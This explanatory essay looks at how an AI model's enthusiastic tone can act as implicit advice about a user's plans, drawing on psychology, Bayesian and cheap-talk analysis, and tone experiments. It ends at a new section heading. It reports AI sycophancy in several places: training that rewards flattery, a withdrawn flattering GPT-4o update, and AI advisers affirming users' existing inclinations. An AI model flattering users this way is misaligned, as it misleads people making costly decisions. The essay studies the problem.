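# An AI Assistant's Enthusiasm as Implicit Advice, and How to Calibrate Its Tone

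## What an assistant's tone is, and how it can act as advice

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. People use assistants to write, code and look things up, and also to get reactions to their plans. A reaction contains facts, estimates and perhaps a verdict. It also has an affective tone, which is the emotional colouring created by word choice, punctuation, emphasis and opening remarks. Expressed enthusiasm is a positive, high-energy tone directed at the user's idea or plan, whether or not the system feels anything. A user who notices enthusiasm in a reply, or its absence, may take it as a recommendation even though the reply makes none.

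Suppose a user plans to leave her job and put $80,000 of savings into a café, and she pastes in a budget. (The figures are invented.) An excited reply might run:

> Oh, a café!! The fit-out takes $50,000, and the remaining $30,000 pays for three months of rent and wages. You break even at about 90 customers a day. The plan can work if you get there within three months! If you don't, the savings are gone. I'd love to go through the numbers with you!

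An even reply:

> Thanks for sending the budget. The fit-out costs $50,000, and the remaining $30,000 pays for three months of rent and wages. You break even at about 90 customers a day. The plan can work if you reach that number within three months, but if you don't, your savings will be gone. I'm happy to go through the numbers with you.

And a flat one:

> The fit-out costs $50,000, and the remaining $30,000 pays for three months of rent and wages. You break even at about 90 customers a day. The plan can work if you reach that number within three months, but if you don't, your savings will be gone. I can go through the numbers with you.

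All three replies contain the same facts and the same stated assessment, meaning the explicit judgment of a plan's merits, risks or chance of success. They differ only in the opening, the closing offer and a few exclamation marks.

A reader could still draw a different conclusion from each reply. After the excited reply, the user might well conclude that the assistant rates her plan highly, and give little weight to the sentence about losing the savings. The even reply gives her little besides its words to interpret, so she is left wondering whether 90 customers a day is realistic on her street. The flat reply could strike her as disapproval that the assistant is too polite to state, or just as curt.

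What she infers from the assistant's tone depends heavily on its baseline, or default, tone. If it answers a request to rename a file with "Great question!", she has little reason to read anything into "Oh, a café!!". But if it sounded thrilled about her last five ideas and sounds flat about this one, she will probably notice.

### What tone is not

"It was really positive about my plan" can describe at least six features of a reply. The table has an example sentence for each, from a possible reply about a café.

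| Feature | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective tone | The emotional colouring of the reply | "Oh, a café!!" |
| Warmth | Friendliness and care toward the person | "Leaving a steady job is hard, and I hope you have people around you." |
| Praise | An explicit positive evaluation of the user, her effort or her work | "Your budget is excellent." |
| Agreement | Endorsement of something the user believes or has decided | "Yes, it's time to leave that job." |
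| Expressed confidence | How sure the reply sounds of its own claims | "I'm certain about the break-even figure." |
| Stated assessment | What the reply puts into words about merits, risks and chances | "The plan can work if you reach 90 customers a day." |

Praise, agreement and emotional validation often occur together, but they don't have to. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) distinguish praise from the other two. A model can disagree with a user and still praise too much, or agree without praising at all. They contrast "I understand why you feel that way", which validates a feeling without evaluating anything, with "That is a brilliant insight", which is an evaluation. In the café case, "This is the most careful budget I've ever seen, and you shouldn't sign the lease" combines disagreement with what is almost certainly overpraise, while "Yes, the lease is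 the main risk" only agrees. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with, validating or praising a user more than the evidence warrants.

Warmth and enthusiasm are easier to confuse. A reply can be warm to the person without being enthusiastic about the plan: "You sound worn out by this job, and I'd want you to have a cushion if the first winter is slow. This budget doesn't give you one." A reply can also gush over the concept and show no concern for the woman paying for it. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies from older ChatGPT models into 17 kinds of humanlike behaviour, with separate entries for simulated enthusiasm, empathy and the emotional framing of an exchange. But it defines simulated enthusiasm partly as cheerfulness that simulates "human warmth", so its definition mixes the two.

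In December 2025, OpenAI added settings to ChatGPT that let users turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down separately, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The company's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, illustrates each setting with answers to the same request for job interview preparation tips, and specifies that turning either setting down should not change the answer's length or completeness.

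The samples also show how hard it is to change only the tone. In the enthusiastic one, a few sharp stories, smart questions and a quick look at the company "will do it", while in the calmer one, preparation "is generally improved by" research and practice. The calmer wording expresses less confidence and arguably gives a different assessment. The warm sample opens with "You've got this", which is a small prediction about how the interview will go.

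A reply can also be excited but unsure, as in "I honestly can't tell whether this will work, and I can't wait to find out!", or flat but very confident, as in "This will close within a year." The difference matters because confidence, when it is accurate, indicates how strong the evidence is, and the user would be sensible to take it into account. It is much less clear whether excitement indicates anything about the evidence.

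These distinctions help in interpreting experiments. If researchers compare a gushing reply that endorses a plan with a blunt reply that rejects it, and people then act differently, the cause could be the tone, the praise, the agreement or the verdict. Many studies of sycophancy have roughly this design.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists commonly describe emotional tone by its valence, which is how positive or negative it is, and its arousal, which is how calm or intense it is. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model arranges emotions around a circle on these two axes. Excitement and contentment are both positive, but excitement is high in arousal and contentment is low.

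The excited café reply has positive valence and high arousal. "This is a sound plan, take your time over the lease" is also positive, but much lower in arousal. "Please don't sign that lease!" is negative and high in arousal. The flat reply is low in arousal and close to neutral in valence. It contains nothing negative, so if the user senses disapproval, she is inferring it, probably by comparing the reply with the one she expected.

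In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same two axes in the internal activity of openly available language models. Positions along these axes correlated with human emotion ratings for 44,728 words. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state along an axis as it wrote, the emotional tone of the text shifted steadily in that direction. The model's sycophancy and its tendency to refuse requests also shifted steadily. This is some reason to expect that a developer who adjusts only an assistant's tone will also change how readily it agrees with users.

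### Where the tone comes from

An assistant is built on a language model, a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing, which enables it to continue text in almost any tone, from that of a condolence letter to that of an advertisement.

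Preference training then narrows the range. The model produces two or more replies to the same request, a rater (a person or another model) judges which is better, and developers adjust the network to make replies like the better one more probable. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an example in which Claude writes two responses to an invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude grades how well the responses follow Anthropic's written principles.

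A rater who chooses between two replies chooses the whole reply, including its tone. If raters even slightly prefer replies that sound happier about their idea, training strengthens that tone along with whatever else made those replies good, even if nobody decided that the assistant should be enthusiastic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering. Training also helps explain why assistants express emotion at all. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), modern training pushes models to act like a character with humanlike traits, and such a character will sometimes sound happy to help.

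Developers can also set the tone without any training, through a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used to make ChatGPT an adviser on a charitable donation. The prompt describes a user who will ask for advice on splitting a £97 lottery prize with a charity, gives an example with someone called Alice, and includes an instruction to stay on topic. It doesn't mention tone, so the adviser's tone came from its training and the conversation. The same is presumably true of many assistants that businesses set up with a paragraph of instructions. Adding a sentence such as "be upbeat about the user's ideas" would have changed the tone for every participant.

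### How often people ask what to do

How often people ask an assistant for advice depends on what counts as advice. Anthropic's researchers used a narrow definition, counting only conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their own lives. About 6% of Claude conversations fit it, or roughly 38,000 of 639,000. Career questions made up 26% of those and personal finance 11%, so the café plan belongs to a sizable category.

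The available categories for ChatGPT are broader. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that "practical guidance" was the most common topic in June 2025, at 29% of messages. Much of that is presumably recipes and exercise routines, so it can't be compared with the 6%. More recently, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists practical guidance among the leading uses and puts the number of people using ChatGPT above 1 billion, so even a small share describing plans would be a lot of people.

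Surveys cover decisions more like the café one. For *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) polled 1,505 American adults in May 2026, of whom 1,163 used chatbots. Among the users, 43% turned to chatbots for major decisions, 34% said a chatbot had played a role in a career change, and 29% said the same of a major financial decision. Most users (73%) said they follow chatbots' recommendations at least sometimes.

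The number of people behind these percentages is less certain. In the same survey, 65% of adults had used a chatbot in the past week, but *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that only about half of American adults use one at all, and about a quarter use one daily. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain the difference. By either estimate, tens of millions of Americans are in a position to ask.

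It is harder to establish whether they then act on the answer. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of these reported having followed the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% even for high-stakes advice. A control group had chatted about hobbies with a version that was not instructed to give advice, and 59.5% of them also reported following its advice. People may remember following advice more than they did. They may also pick up advice from conversation that nobody designed as advice, which is how an assistant's tone could influence them. Self-reports can't separate these two explanations.

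Maier and colleagues studied a decision with money at stake. Participants chose how to split the £97 after a live chat with the AI adviser, after a chat with another person, or with no advice. They rated the AI as more sycophantic than the human advisers and considerably more trustworthy. The researchers coded 87% of the AI advisers and 47% of the human advisers as affirming what the participant was inclined to do. Average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice, but the differences were not statistically significant. A study of this size could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

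Averages would miss another kind of influence. If an adviser approves of whatever people already intend, the mean donation will stay the same, but each person may become surer of a choice that a franker adviser might have led them to question. For someone about to resign and sign a lease, this influence could matter most.

Neither experiment varied tone by itself, so they leave open whether tone changes decisions. Would the user with $80,000 choose differently after the excited reply than after the flat one if the facts and the stated assessment were identical?

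The other question is what the tone should depend on. It could depend on the quality of the plan, the user's excitement, what she asked for, or whether she has already signed the lease. It could also stay the same whatever she proposes. A developer can't avoid this choice by removing tone, because she may read even the flat reply, the closest thing to a reply without tone, as a no.

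## How people turn an adviser's enthusiasm into a judgement of the plan

An adviser's excitement can change a listener's opinion of a plan in several ways. The listener may infer that the adviser has seen something good in the plan. She may catch the excitement and mistake her good mood for a good opinion of the plan. Or she may take the excitement for confidence and trust the adviser more. Psychologists have studied all of these effects with human or fictional advisers, and some of the best-known results are less reliable than their reputation suggests.

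### Feelings used as information

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reports two experiments on how people decide whether they are satisfied with their lives. The two psychologists proposed that people ask themselves how they feel about their lives instead of going through the evidence, and that their current mood affects the answer even when that mood has an unrelated cause.

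In the first experiment, which Schwarz and Clore (2003) recalled in *Mood as Information*, 61 students described a happy or sad event from their own lives in detail and then rated their lives as a whole. They sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The researchers told some students that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing. Students who had described a sad event rated their lives lower, unless they could blame the room for how they felt. The feeling itself seems to have lowered the ratings, since the students who blamed the room had also just described a bad memory, and it hardly affected their ratings. This is evidence against the rival theory that a bad mood works by bringing bad memories to mind.

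In the second experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town phoned people either on the first sunny days of spring or several days into a rainy spell. People reported less satisfaction with their lives when it was raining, unless the interviewer had first casually asked how the weather was.

In both experiments, pointing to another source for the mood made a difference only when the mood was bad. Schwarz and Clore had expected this, because people look for explanations of sad moods more than of happy ones. If they are right, users are unlikely to correct for an assistant's cheerfulness. People don't question the pleasant feeling they get from an excited reply, and because the user has that feeling while reading about her café, it will seem to be about the café.

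The weather result has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, calculated that the original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed in the past year. He cited an Australian survey with 90,000 observations in which the effect was basically zero, and an American sample of a million people in which there was no effect. But Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, described what appears to be the same Australian work as robust evidence that day-to-day weather affects reported life satisfaction. The two descriptions could both be right if the effect is real but tiny, since a sample that large can reveal differences nobody would notice.

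Simonsohn doesn't think this refutes the theory. The big surveys didn't measure mood, and weather changes mood very little, so they mostly show that weather was a poor choice for testing mood's effects. The theory therefore relies more than it should on the room experiment, which had 61 students. Other evidence is mixed. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments that put people in good or bad moods but barely changed their reports about work, health and personality. *Associations Between Positive and Negative Affect and the Way People Perceive Their Health Goals* found that people who were in a good mood at the time saw their health goals as more attainable, but this was a correlation, and making progress on a goal can also improve someone's mood.

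A plausible guess that would reconcile these is that mood matters most when people have no ready answer. Someone who has held a job for six years already knows whether the workload is too heavy, but someone thinking about a café that doesn't exist yet has much less to go on, so her mood can affect her answer more.

### Catching a mood from text

An assistant's tone can work through the user's mood only if the reply changes that mood. Emotional contagion is the tendency to pick up other people's emotions. Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson, whose 1994 book made the term standard, attributed much of it to automatic copying of faces, voices and postures, none of which a typed reply has.

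In the largest test with text, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) altered the Facebook news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, hiding some of their friends' emotional posts. Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, by about a tenth of a percentage point. The effect was tiny, and counting words is a crude way to measure what people feel. A reply about your own plan to leave your job presumably affects you more than a friend's holiday post does, but three exclamation marks probably still wouldn't change your mood much.

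### Emotions as social information

A reader can also use an adviser's emotion as evidence without feeling anything herself. This is half of the social psychologist Gerben van Kleef's emotions as social information (EASI) model. Emotions follow from how a person judges a situation. People are happy when something serves their goals and angry when someone gets in the way. An observer can therefore use a person's emotion to infer how that person judges the situation. If my colleague is delighted that Anna got the promotion, my colleague probably thinks well of Anna, and perhaps I should too. The other half of the model concerns the observer's own reactions, meaning the mood she catches and how much she likes the person expressing the emotion.

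The two routes, catching the adviser's mood and drawing inferences from it, usually predict the same thing, so they are hard to tell apart. *The persuasive power of emotions* (Van Kleef, van den Berg and Heerdink, 2015) separated them by using bad news. In the first experiment, 43 students read a newspaper article about a proposal to drop bobsleighing from the Olympics, in which a Dutch official was either happy or sad about the idea. The happy version should make readers like bobsleighing more if they catch the official's mood, but less if they infer that the official is glad to see it go. Readers rated bobsleighing's positive qualities at 68 out of 100 after the sad version and 54 after the happy one, as inference predicts. The statistics are weak (a one-tailed test on a small sample, and no significant difference on negative qualities), but a second experiment with 101 students and two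 other topics found the same pattern.

That second experiment also had a neutral version. One of the topics was a plan to cancel a television game show called Lingo. Across both topics, positive ratings averaged 57 when the source was sad about the plan, 46 when he expressed no emotion, and 43 when he was happy about it. Only the sad version differed significantly from the neutral one. Another experiment, in which 55 students watched a man in the street talk about Greenpeace, had a similar result. Their opinion of Greenpeace fell by about 7 points when he was angry. It rose by about 4 when he was happy, but that change was not significant.

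These samples are too small to rule out an effect of happiness. But they suggest that, compared with a neutral reply, an enthusiastic one may improve people's judgement of a plan less than a disappointed one worsens it. Many experiments cannot show this difference because they compare only positive and negative versions.

Inferring something from another person's emotion takes effort, so the EASI model predicts that tone will influence careful readers more than careless ones through this route. In a further experiment, 130 students read an interview about adding kite surfing to the Olympics, next to a photo of the interviewed journalist looking happy or sad. Their positive ratings were 77 with the happy photo and 63 with the sad one. Among students who also had to keep a ten-digit phone number in their heads, the ratings were 72 and 70, so the journalist's expression made little difference.

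In the experiment closest to an assistant's reply, people received feedback on their own work. Van Kleef, Homan and colleagues (2009) had 35 teams of four students practise a military computer simulation. A leader, played by an actor on video, then described what the team could improve, such as working faster and communicating efficiently. Every team heard the same script, except that he ended by saying he was either "really happy" or "really angry". He smiled and sounded upbeat in the happy version, and frowned and clenched his fists in the angry one.

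Although the teams heard the same criticisms, those with the happy leader thought he was satisfied with their performance, and those with the angry leader thought he had expected more. Teams with the happy leader also felt better and liked him more, so both routes were at work. Teams that scored high on a questionnaire measuring motivation to process information thoroughly performed better after the angry feedback, while teams that scored low performed better after the happy feedback. The most natural reading is that the high-scoring teams concluded they needed to improve, while the low-scoring teams were just in a better or worse mood.

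This is only limited evidence about text. The actor had a face and a voice, and "I'm really happy" states his reaction as well as conveying a tone. There was also no neutral version. Even so, a listener can evidently hear a list of faults in a cheerful voice and conclude that things are going fine. Roughly the same worry applies to an excited reply about a café, where a reader may see the sentence on losing the savings and still conclude that the plan is fine.

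In earlier work on the model, Van Kleef attributes the effects of other people's emotions mainly to the observer's own feelings when the two are cooperating, and mainly to inference when they are competing. An assistant is supposed to be on the user's side, which would suggest that its enthusiasm works mainly through the user's own feelings. But written tone seems to have little effect on mood, and the results of experiments that used text favoured inference, so inference seems more important for typed replies.

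### The confidence heuristic

People also judge advisers by how sure they sound. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One gave moderate estimates that roughly matched how often he was right, and the other gave extreme ones. Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser and thought he knew more. In the third experiment, they also believed he had been right more often. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), which seems to describe the same work, reports that both advisers called the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, and that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

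Following a confident adviser is sometimes sensible. In experiments by Janet Sniezek and Lyn Van Swol (2001), real advisers expressed whatever confidence they had, and people trusted the confident ones more. That trust was reasonable because, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*, confidence and accuracy went together, and the advisers earned more when the people they advised were right.

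Sah and colleagues studied what happens when an adviser's confidence doesn't match their accuracy. In their second study, 377 people guessed the weights of strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each person could then revise the guess after seeing an estimate from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%, and within each group some were always right and others always wrong. The researchers measured the advice's influence by how far people moved from their first guess toward it, as a share of the distance between the two.

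| What people could learn about the adviser's accuracy | Movement toward a confident adviser | Movement toward an unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Told after every guess | 72% | 63% (no significant difference) |
| Could pay a lottery ticket to find out | 77% | 54% |
| Nothing | 93% | 60% |

When feedback was free, accuracy mattered rather than confidence, and people gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Without feedback, people had only confidence to go on. The middle row is arguably the most worrying, because when feedback cost a lottery ticket, only 35% of people with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of people with an unsure one. So confident advisers were more persuasive, and people also checked them less.

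Some people reason differently. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, presumably because they know that forecasting is hard. It also found that advisers look more expert if their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. This variation suggests that they are responding to the evidence. The same should apply to enthusiasm, though these experiments didn't test it.

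An adviser can be excited without being confident, so the confidence heuristic applies to tone only to the extent that excited wording also sounds sure. It often does, as in "This is going to be amazing!", which is also a forecast. But someone who takes "I can't wait to see how this goes!" as a sign of expertise is inferring it from excitement alone, and these experiments provide no evidence about how many people do that.

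### Displayed passion in pitches

Business pitches are a more realistic setting, although the person pitching is selling the plan rather than advising on it. Xiao-Ping Chen, Xin Yao and Suresh Kotha (2009) tested whether passion and preparedness persuade investors. They measured passion by signs such as animated expressions, gestures and a varied tone of voice, and preparedness by whether the pitch was thoughtful, coherent and supported by facts. In both a laboratory experiment and a study of venture capitalists judging a business plan competition, only preparedness made people more willing to invest.

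Later studies found more evidence that passion helps a pitch. Cheryl Mitteness, Richard Sudek and Melissa Cardon (2012) found that angel investors, who put in their own money, rated ventures higher when the founders seemed passionate, though this depended on the investor's personality. Scott Shane, Will Drover and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to watch pitches with more or less displayed passion, and the more passionate pitches attracted more interest. Lin Jiang, Dezhi Yin and Dong Liu (2019) used software to score facial expressions in crowdfunding videos. Stronger peaks of joy were associated with more funding, but holding peak joy for too long was associated with less.

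The disagreement probably has to do with who is deciding. Professional investors see hundreds of pitches, so they have had far more chances than amateur backers to learn that most founders are excited. A founder's passion can also matter regardless of the quality of the idea, because a passionate founder may keep going when the business gets difficult. This reason doesn't apply to an adviser, and certainly not to an AI assistant, which won't be running the business.

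### What enthusiasm is worth as evidence

Setting psychology aside, how much should a reader learn from an enthusiastic reply? It depends on how often the assistant is enthusiastic about good plans and how often about bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a plan is good after an enthusiastic reply:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{enthusiastic}) = \frac{P(\text{enthusiastic} \mid \text{good}) \, P(\text{good})}{P(\text{enthusiastic} \mid \text{good}) \, P(\text{good}) + P(\text{enthusiastic} \mid \text{bad}) \, P(\text{bad})}$$

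Suppose that 30% of plans are good. A selective assistant is enthusiastic about 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones. An effusive assistant is enthusiastic about 95% of the good plans and 85% of the bad ones. (All of these numbers are invented.) If each of them replies to 1,000 plans, the results are:

| | Selective assistant | Effusive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic replies to good plans | 270 | 285 |
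| Enthusiastic replies to bad plans | 210 | 595 |
| Chance of a good plan after enthusiasm | 56% | 32% |
| Flat replies to good plans | 30 | 15 |
| Flat replies to bad plans | 490 | 105 |
| Chance of a good plan after flatness | 6% | 12.5% |

Enthusiasm from the selective assistant is informative, since it raises the chance from 30% to 56%. Enthusiasm from the effusive assistant moves it by only about 2 points. The two assistants could give identical replies to this plan, but they respond differently to other plans, and the user can't see that in the reply she is reading.

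When the effusive assistant is enthusiastic about a plan, a user who mistakes it for the selective one will think the plan has a 56% chance of being good, when the chance is really 32%. This happens often, because the effusive assistant is enthusiastic about 88% of plans. Averaged over all 1,000 plans, users who make this mistake will put the chance that their plan is good at about 50%, when only 30% of the plans are. If they all go ahead whenever they think the chance is above 50%, 595 of them will go ahead with bad plans, compared with 210 if the assistant really were selective.

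The calculation treats tone as the only evidence, but a reply usually states an assessment too. Tone then adds evidence only if it differs between good and bad plans that received the same assessment. Suppose the stated assessment alone justifies moving from 30% to 56%, and the assistant is excited simply because it is writing something favourable. A reader who counts the excitement as separate evidence of the same strength will count the same evidence twice and end up at 79%. In the café case, this error is arguably more realistic than ignoring the words and going by the exclamation marks. She would read "the plan can work", notice the exclamation marks, and count both.

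### Why costless praise can lose its meaning

Enthusiasm from the effusive assistant is nearly worthless because the assistant shows it for nearly every plan. Economists have a theory of why this might happen. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what is now called cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. They studied how much an adviser can convey through such messages to a listener who knows less and wants something slightly different.

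Suppose a plan's quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants her opinion of the plan to match its quality. The adviser wants her opinion to be higher than that by a small amount b, perhaps because he likes to see her happy. He can't credibly give precise ratings, because if she believed them he would add b to each one, and she would learn to subtract it. He can only credibly tell her which broad range a plan falls in. When b is 0.1, the most informative arrangement has just two messages, in which he is unenthusiastic about plans below 0.3 and enthusiastic about plans above it. She then takes the average of the range, so her opinion is 0.15 if he is unenthusiastic and 0.65 if he is enthusiastic. This is stable because, for a plan at exactly 0.3, he would like her opinion to be 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he gains nothing by switching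 messages.

As b grows, the adviser is enthusiastic about a wider range of plans. At b = 0.2, the cutoff for enthusiasm falls to 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, even two messages can't convey different information about the plan, so a sensible listener ignores whatever the adviser says.

This is relevant even if a language model doesn't want anything, because if training rewards replies that please people about their plans, it pushes in the same direction as b. The assistant also has less to lose by being enthusiastic than a person does. A friend who praises a terrible café will be embarrassed when it closes, and an investor who praises it might have to put money into it, but the assistant has nothing like that at stake in the conversation.

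Crawford and Sobel's listener knows how biased her adviser is, so she loses information but isn't misled. The user in the Bayesian example loses information and is also misled, because she misjudges how enthusiastic the assistant usually is. Whether easy enthusiasm is merely useless or harmful therefore depends on whether users know that baseline.

### Why users may not learn the baseline

It is hard for a user to learn an assistant's baseline from ordinary use, because she sees replies to her own plans and mostly submits ones she already thinks are good. The selective assistant is enthusiastic about 90% of good plans and the effusive one about 95%, so she would have to see how they respond to bad plans to tell them apart.

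Outcomes don't help her much either, because a café takes a year or more to fail, and if she drops the idea after a flat reply, she never finds out whether it would have worked. She is like the participants in Sah and colleagues' study who got no feedback and could not tell the advisers who were always right from those who were always wrong.

When people aren't told the right answers, they may judge an adviser by whether he agrees with them. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* found that people learned how accurate an adviser was this way if he formed his opinions independently. But judging by agreement distorts trust if the two tend to make the same mistakes. An assistant that knows the café only from the user's hopeful description is not independent of her. If she has overlooked the slow winter months, its reply may overlook them too, and its agreement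 will look like confirmation.

First impressions can also last. In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with using unclear advice to confirm what they already believed. If an assistant is excited and right about something easy in the first week, people might keep trusting it for a long time afterwards.

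### When a usually excited assistant goes flat

With repeated exposure, users learn how the assistant usually sounds, so they notice a change. If a user who knows her assistant is effusive starts out 30% confident in a plan, an enthusiastic reply should raise her confidence by only about 2 percentage points. A flat reply is rare but much more informative, and she is right to be discouraged by it, because it should lower her confidence to 12.5%.

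But a flat reply can have other causes. The developer may have released a new version, or she may have turned down the enthusiasm setting months ago and forgotten. Suppose the new version is flat about 60% of good plans and 70% of bad ones. A flat reply should then lower the chance that her plan is good only from 30% to 27%. If she still has the old version in mind, she will put the chance at 12.5%, and may give up the plan only because of a software update. If she had also taken the old version's enthusiasm at face value, as if the assistant were selective, a single flat reply will lower her estimate from its usual 56% to 6%.

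In van Kleef's experiments with neutral or before-and-after comparisons, negative emotion had clearer effects than positive emotion. This suggests that a discouraging tone deserves at least as much attention as excessive enthusiasm. It gets less, probably because people who are put off a plan, such as opening a café, don't complain about it afterwards.

### From human advisers to software

These findings matter for AI assistants because people react this way even to advisers they never meet. Price and Stone's advisers were fictional, Sah and colleagues' were numbers on a screen, and participants knew the official who was sad about bobsleighing only from a couple of sentences. An assistant gives people much more to draw conclusions from.

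But they did think a person was behind it, and the inference partly depends on that. My colleague's delight about Anna is evidence because something about Anna probably caused it. An assistant may sound delighted because its system prompt tells it to. A user who knows this should discount the delight, but she shouldn't assume that the tone is unrelated to the plan. Models learn from text written by people, who tend to sound more excited about better ideas, so some of that connection may survive training. To find out how much survives, we would have to measure the percentages in the Bayesian example for each assistant.

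People may read less into an adviser's enthusiasm if they doubt it is sincere. Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* describes six experiments with 6,400 people, who found speakers who expressed fear or sadness less authentic than neutral ones, even when they agreed with the message. Users have more reason to doubt a program's feelings than a person's. But the experiments tested negative emotions in public appeals about issues such as climate change, and people may be less suspicious of someone who is happy for them.

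Enthusiasm can affect a person's judgement through their mood, whatever they believe about the adviser. A film score can cheer people up even though they know it has no opinion of their plans. So whatever small effect cheerful text has on mood should be about the same when software writes it, even for users who are certain that the software feels nothing.

The confidence heuristic probably applies to enthusiasm too. *Trust is a two way street* describes the link between advisers' confidence and their accuracy as weak to nonexistent, and notes that people rely on confidence even when advisers inflate it strategically. Enthusiasm might reduce scrutiny in a similar way, which is the main concern. Calanchini (2016) found that readers distinguished strong arguments from weak ones when the source was angry, but were equally persuaded by both when the source expressed other emotions. If an excited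 assistant also makes users less sensitive to the quality of an argument, they will examine the budget in its reply less closely than they would in a duller reply.

Users can test an assistant's enthusiasm more easily than a human adviser's. A human adviser would remember being tested with a bad plan, and might be insulted, but with an assistant you can open a new conversation and paste in a plan that you know is bad. This takes about five minutes, though probably almost nobody does it. If the assistant responds enthusiastically to three different bad plans, the odds that it is the effusive assistant and not the selective one go up by a factor of about 23. The plans have to be bad in the way that real plans are bad, since even a very effusive assistant may not praise a plan that is obviously impossible.

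## Experiments that change only how the assistant sounds

To test whether tone changes decisions, researchers would have to give people the same facts and the same stated assessment in different tones, then compare what they do. Four recent experiments come fairly close. In each, researchers altered a language model's manner and had people talk with it before they bought a subscription, voted on a budget, gave money to charity or ranked stocks. All four also changed something besides tone, and most of the differences they found are small enough that those other changes, or chance, could explain them.

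### Enthusiasm and sales

Only one of the four experiments set out to vary enthusiasm. Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment, reported in *Persuasive or Neutral?*, on Tern, a trip-planning website, between November 2024 and April 2025. Users who opened the site's chat got one of three versions of the assistant at random, without knowing they were in an experiment. All three versions ran on GPT-4o with the same basic instructions to act as a travel agent. The enthusiastic version's system prompt added "a positive enthusiastic tone", the persona of "a charming hotel concierge", and emojis where appropriate. The neutral version's prompt added only "a neutral expressionless tone", and the third version had no instruction about tone.

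| | Enthusiastic | Neutral | No tone instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who chatted | 86 | 105 | 91 |
| Bought a subscription | 13 (15.1%) | 15 (14.3%) | 5 (5.5%) |
| Clicked a partner's link | 17 (19.8%) | 21 (20.0%) | 18 (19.8%) |

The enthusiastic and neutral assistants sold subscriptions at about the same rate. The paper's p-value of 0.024, which would normally make the difference significant, is almost certainly an error, because the 95% confidence interval for the same comparison runs from −0.87 to 0.74 (in log odds), with zero near the middle. Recalculating from the counts gives a p-value of about 0.87. The data are compatible with anything from enthusiasm lowering the subscription rate by 9 percentage points to raising it by 11.

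Jirpongopas and colleagues emphasise that both groups with a tone instruction bought more than the group without one. It's hard to see how tone could explain this. GPT-4o shows some enthusiasm by default, and one reply in the group without an instruction recommends a "legendary" barbecue restaurant for its "mouth-watering brisket". The default assistant was presumably more enthusiastic than the neutral version and less so than the concierge. If more enthusiasm steadily raised or lowered sales, the default's sales should have been between the other two, but they were lower than both.

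Chance is a plausible explanation. A single test of whether the three subscription rates differ at all gives a p-value of about 0.08, and one more subscriber in the third group would have made its difference from the enthusiastic group non-significant too.

Enthusiasm had a clearer effect on how much people wrote. Messages to the enthusiastic assistant were about 11 words longer than messages to either of the others, but people didn't send more of them. The concierge persona could have caused this, since people might explain more to a charming hotel employee than to an unnamed program. The emojis could also have affected the results. Li, Chan and Kim (2019) found that emoticons made human customer-service staff seem warmer but less competent, so the emojis could have cancelled out a benefit of enthusiasm as easily as created one.

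Users also showed no sign of catching the assistant's mood. Those who talked with the neutral version used a larger share of positive emotion words than those with the enthusiastic one. This might only reflect the longer messages in the enthusiastic group, which had more room for place names and dates.

Even a large, clean effect on subscriptions would be only indirect evidence about advice. Subscribers were buying the planner, and nobody had asked it whether the trip was a good idea. Similarly, tone could affect whether the woman with the café plan keeps paying for ChatGPT without affecting her decision about the lease.

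### Greetings, emojis and a case against the experts

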